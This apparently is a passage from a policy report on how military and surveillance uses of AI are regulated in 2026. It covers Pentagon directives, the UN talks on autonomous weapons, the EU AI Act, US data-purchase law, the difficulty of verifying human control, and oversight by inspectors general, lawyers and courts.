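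The Pentagon wants faster legal reviews for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a press release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, says that lawyers should generally finish within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials who refuse a request to use such a weapon must document their reasons and send them to a task force, but the release mentions no such duty for those who approve one. Refusing therefore takes extra work, as with the prosecutors in Shanghai. Ten days may be enough to review a device that jams a drone's radio, but it is probably too short for an automatic gun that fires over a town.

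### The Pentagon's directive and its revision

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. An autonomous weapon must pass realistic tests, and senior officials must approve it before development and again before fielding. Some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases do not need this approval, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when the military need is urgent. The Pentagon must tell Congress about changes to the directive within 30 days and send it regular reports on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon monitors its own compliance.

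In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of September at the latest for updating the directive. In late September, a news report on the UN talks still described the 2023 version. The memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command but does not say whether the requirement for human judgment should stay.

The memorandum also rescinded a 2024 Biden memorandum and its guidance. That guidance had banned specific uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, and removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The new memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which adds little to existing law. If an agency may lawfully buy a whole city's location data, this wording does not stop it. A classified annex may contain stricter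 limits, but the public cannot read it, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue. The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or prevent its use, which would remove one of the few outside checks.

Military doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. Bloomberg obtained targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the principles describe future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggest that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. They also state that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires clear ethical guidelines, but they don't provide any. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions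 and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This reply could be consistent with the doctrine, which is about the future, but a description of current practice is a weak guarantee from a government that plans to change it.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, restricts weapons such as mines and bans blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. At the review conference in 2021, most states wanted negotiations on binding rules, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel did the most to prevent them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

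In September 2026, an expert group chaired by the Netherlands agreed on a text that could become the basis for a treaty. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats had first removed requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable, and that a person check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. The second requirement could have covered decision-support systems, which armies use far more than they use autonomous weapons.

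The review conference in November was supposed to decide whether to negotiate rules on AI weapons. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the proposal was weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", and overnight it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 on Saturday morning the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 they had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the conference's president confirmed the dispute over "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

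The states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) notes that the expert group may still recommend a binding protocol. But the states that would not accept the word "negotiate" can veto the result.

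The main positions are:

- The United States opposes binding rules. Before the conference it proposed taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).
- Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. It also delayed the start by demanding limits on the participation of the EU and campaign groups, as The Insider reports.
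- China was open to a protocol in November, according to Guardian reporting relayed by RBC-Ukraine. In 2021 it supported a ban on use only, which would let it keep developing the weapons. It has also defined the weapons it finds unacceptable very narrowly, as ones that nobody can stop once they have started. A drone with an off switch would fall outside that definition.
- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for negotiations. Many states that want a treaty, along with the Red Cross, would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict the rest.

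Reports conflict on what France and Germany wanted. WGCU listed them among at least 50 countries seeking a timetable for binding rules, while The Insider reported that the two countries wanted only a political commitment. They may have wanted a political commitment first and a treaty later, or they may have changed their position during the week.

Votes in the UN General Assembly show broad support for new rules on autonomous weapons, but they are not binding. A 2024 resolution passed by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States voted against it after supporting the 2024 resolution. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution, and the Red Cross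 counted 163 states that supported its call to negotiate.

In December 2025 the Assembly also voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The United States, Britain and France had publicly committed in 2022 to human control over nuclear weapons. Their votes suggest that they prefer to word their own commitments, though they may have objected to other parts of the resolution.

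Support for voluntary rules has weakened too. At the February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a declaration on matters such as human responsibility, testing and training, but the United States and China declined. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a similar document in Seoul in 2024. Governments that won't endorse non-binding principles are unlikely to accept a treaty with inspections.

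### Would a treaty without the major powers help?

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. A Human Rights Watch adviser said such treaties can take as little as 15 months. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but over time, according to WGCU, it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile. A treaty on autonomous weapons might have a similar effect on countries that don't join, and its members could also refuse to export cameras and computers for banned weapons.

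Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian invasion. States are least likely to keep to a treaty when they think the weapon it bans might save them, and many armies now see autonomous drones that way.

Even a strong CCW protocol would probably not cover some forms of domestic repression, because the convention applies to armed conflict and its amended first article excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A government could use a drone against its own protesters without breaking a protocol that banned using it against foreign soldiers. Human-rights law forbids killing peaceful protesters with any weapon, but a treaty that also covered policing would let other states object when a government bought the drones, before it used them.

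### Police, intelligence services and bought data

The European Union's AI Act is one of the strictest laws on police face recognition. Since February 2025 it has generally banned police from using AI to identify people from a distance in real time in public places. Police may still do so to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. National regulators enforce the ban, but each country decides whether its own public bodies can be fined.

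In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, so the EU's AI Act would not let police identify marchers live. But looser rules for recorded footage would apply if police filmed the march and identified people the next day. Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest that June, and police later said they would not penalise those who took part. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers at least as much as the Act did.

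The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever uses it. Suppose a city's police and its domestic intelligence service can both use the same cameras and software. Under the Act, the police need approval to look for a thief, but the intelligence service needs none to follow an opposition politician. The Act would apply again if the service passed the system to the police for ordinary investigations, but outsiders would have to find out about the transfer. National law and human-rights law still bind the service, so the exemption does not make spying on politicians legal, but it removes the Act's requirements for documents and approvals that could reveal the spying.

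The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to national-security activities, though they are still expected to respect international law. Where it applies, the convention requires parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people a way to complain. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified it. The parties review each other's progress, and no court enforces the convention.

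American law treats data differently depending on how the government gets it. A 1986 law limits when phone and internet companies can give the government customer records without legal process, but it does not cover data brokers. In 2024 Congress banned brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. A broker may therefore be free to sell an American's location history to the FBI, even though selling the same data to the Chinese government would be illegal.

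The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have required American agencies to get a court order before buying such data. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it, and no similar bill proposed since is known to have become law. Agencies say bought data helps them find kidnappers and terrorists quickly. That is a good argument for an emergency exception, but not for letting them search everyone's movements without a court order.

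### What Congress proposed in 2026

In March 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to kill without human authorisation, conduct mass surveillance of Americans or launch a nuclear weapon. The first two bans cover the same uses as Anthropic's restrictions and would apply to every supplier, but the bill binds nobody unless Congress passes it. On nuclear weapons, Congress has so far enacted only a statement of policy, which is in the defence act of December 2024 and carries no penalty. It says that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

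The Senate's main proposal in the 2027 defence bill would expand autonomous weapons rather than limit them. Section 917 of the Senate committee's version would authorise a military command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line and authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In October the provision was only in the Senate's version. Putting scattered drone programmes under one commander makes sense, but a command that wants to field weapons quickly should not be the only judge of whether they work.

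The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for Congress to legislate. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a goal of having the command operating by October 2027. According to the memo, if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress still has some leverage because it controls the money, and the Senate would have to confirm the command's four-star general and could ask the nominee to commit to human control.

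### Why compliance is hard to check

Suppose two countries agree that a person must approve every drone strike, and each drone's software has a setting that makes it wait for an operator's confirmation. A technician could switch that setting off in seconds, and the drone would look the same. Even after an attack, public information often does not show how far people were involved, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

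Random inspections work much better for hardware than for software. If 5% of a country's 1,000 missiles were a banned type, inspectors who examined 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the same share of its drones had the approval setting switched off, the country could restore it the night before the inspection, and the inspectors would find nothing. They could ask to read the software, but a rival who can read it may learn how to fool the drones. They would also have to confirm that the drones use the same code in battle.

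Inspectors could instead examine procedures by reading training manuals, interviewing operators, and comparing the number of operators with the number of attacks. If 20 operators supposedly approved 1,200 strikes in ten minutes, each had ten seconds per strike, so the approvals meant very little. But an army can write a good manual and ignore it, and few armies would let a rival interview their operators during a war. These inspections are more realistic between allies, or when a supplier makes them a condition of a sale.

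Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, who study arms control, suggested a way to keep evidence without revealing it. A state would record every strike, including the video and the operator's command, and give an international body a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code calculated from the file. If someone later alleged an illegal attack, the state would hand over the file, and the body could recalculate the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered the file after the state submitted the fingerprint. The original record could still be misleading, because an operator could have pressed "confirm" for every target the software chose. The state could also deny that the drone was its own.

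A channel for reporting incidents needs less trust. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI, Axios reported. If American software attacked a Chinese patrol boat by mistake, the US could explain before China retaliated. But China might not answer. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. The channel also can't stop an exchange that is over in 20 seconds, or prevent a government from calling a deliberate attack an accident. The channel would be more useful if both sides agreed in advance what evidence they would share, such as a drone's target list, and how soon.

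Limits on where, when and at what autonomous weapons may be used look more promising. Suppose two civilian vehicles an hour enter each square kilometre of a battlefield, and a drone's software mistakes 1% of those it sees for military trucks. The number it will see is roughly

2 × area in km² × time in hours

A drone that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes will come across about a third of a vehicle on average, and the chance that it attacks one by mistake is about 0.3%. If it searches 25 square kilometres for six hours, it will come across about 300 vehicles and is about 95% likely to mistake at least one for a target, unless it finds a real target first.

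Some of these limits are also easier to check, because a breach can leave physical evidence. If autonomous weapons were banned from attacking in towns, investigators who found a drone in the ruins of an apartment building would need to show only that it had no working link to an operator, without having to work out whether anybody had meaningful control. After the attack in Zaporizhzhia, the missing antennas would have been strong evidence of a breach. Armies would resist such a rule because much fighting takes place in towns. They could also deceive investigators by fitting a drone with an unused antenna, but the rule would still be harder to evade than a promise about a setting.

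### Checks inside the government

Because outsiders can verify so little, oversight depends heavily on people inside the government who can see secret records. Inspectors general investigate their own agencies and report to Congress. But the defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating some secret operations, as long as he tells Congress why. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law requiring notice to Congress, but did not reinstate them. Inspectors who can lose their jobs without notice have a reason to avoid the most important investigations.

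Military lawyers can object before a strike, but the commander decides. American law forbids Pentagon officials from interfering with the independent advice of the services' top lawyers, but it does not stop a defence secretary from replacing them. In February 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said that he did not want "roadblocks" to the president's orders. Some lawyers are probably too cautious, but those who see their superiors removed may stop raising doubtful cases.

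A government can also weaken these offices by cutting their staff. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half. Congress had required a centre for the protection of civilians, but the law did not prevent staff cuts before the strike on Minab. A law that creates an office also needs to guarantee its staff and its role in planning.

Courts are more independent, but the person harmed has to get a court to hear the case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their messages, since its targets were secret. AI surveillance makes this harder to show, since people will rarely know that software has read their messages. American courts also avoid ruling on the military's choice of targets. In 2010 the federal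 appeals court in Washington refused to decide a case brought by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that the US had bombed in 1998, apparently on bad intelligence.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policy before it used the technology again. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using face recognition to help find and arrest Nikolay Glukhin, who had carried a cardboard figure of a jailed activist on the Moscow metro. By then Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights and no longer accepted that it had to obey the court, so the ruling was unlikely to change what its police did.

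Legislatures can cut off funding, as the US Congress did in 2003 to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme meant to search huge collections of personal records for signs of terrorism. Journalists later found that some of the research had continued under other names at the National Security Agency. A ban on a named programme is easy to evade, so Congress would do better to ban the activity itself and require officials to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that nobody is doing it.

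Independent oversight is possible even when the evidence is secret. In Britain, under a 2016 law, a minister who wants to intercept someone's messages generally needs approval from a senior judge who can see the secret evidence. The judges' office also inspects the agencies afterwards. A similar judge could rule on any search across a whole population's data, or inspect a targeting system's logs. This would slow some investigations, and judges may approve nearly everything. But at least one person whom the minister could not easily dismiss would see the request and could refuse it.

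| Rule | What it requires | Whom it binds | Main exemption | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Legal review of new weapons | Parties to the 1977 protocol | Possibly decision-support software | Each state, on itself |
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgment, testing, senior approval | The Pentagon | CIA; some ship and base defences; urgent waivers | The Pentagon |
| June 2026 US memorandum | No unauthorised or unlawful surveillance with AI | US national-security agencies | Any surveillance that is otherwise lawful | The president and agency heads |
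| CCW mandate of November 2026 | Elaborate an instrument within two years | 128 parties | Riots and policing | Nobody |
| General Assembly resolutions | Call for new rules | Nobody | None needed | Nobody |
| A Coruña declaration | Principles for military AI | 35 states, politically | States that declined, including the US and China | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Almost no live face recognition by police | EU police forces, among others | Military, defence and national security | National regulators and courts |
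| Council of Europe convention | AI consistent with human rights and democracy | States that ratify it | Defence; national security | Review by the other parties |
| US law on location data | Usually a warrant for a phone company's records | US police and agencies | Data bought from brokers, as agencies read the law | Courts, if the person finds out |
| US nuclear policy statement of 2024 | Positive human action to carry out a nuclear decision | The US government, as policy | No penalty attached | Congress, through funding |
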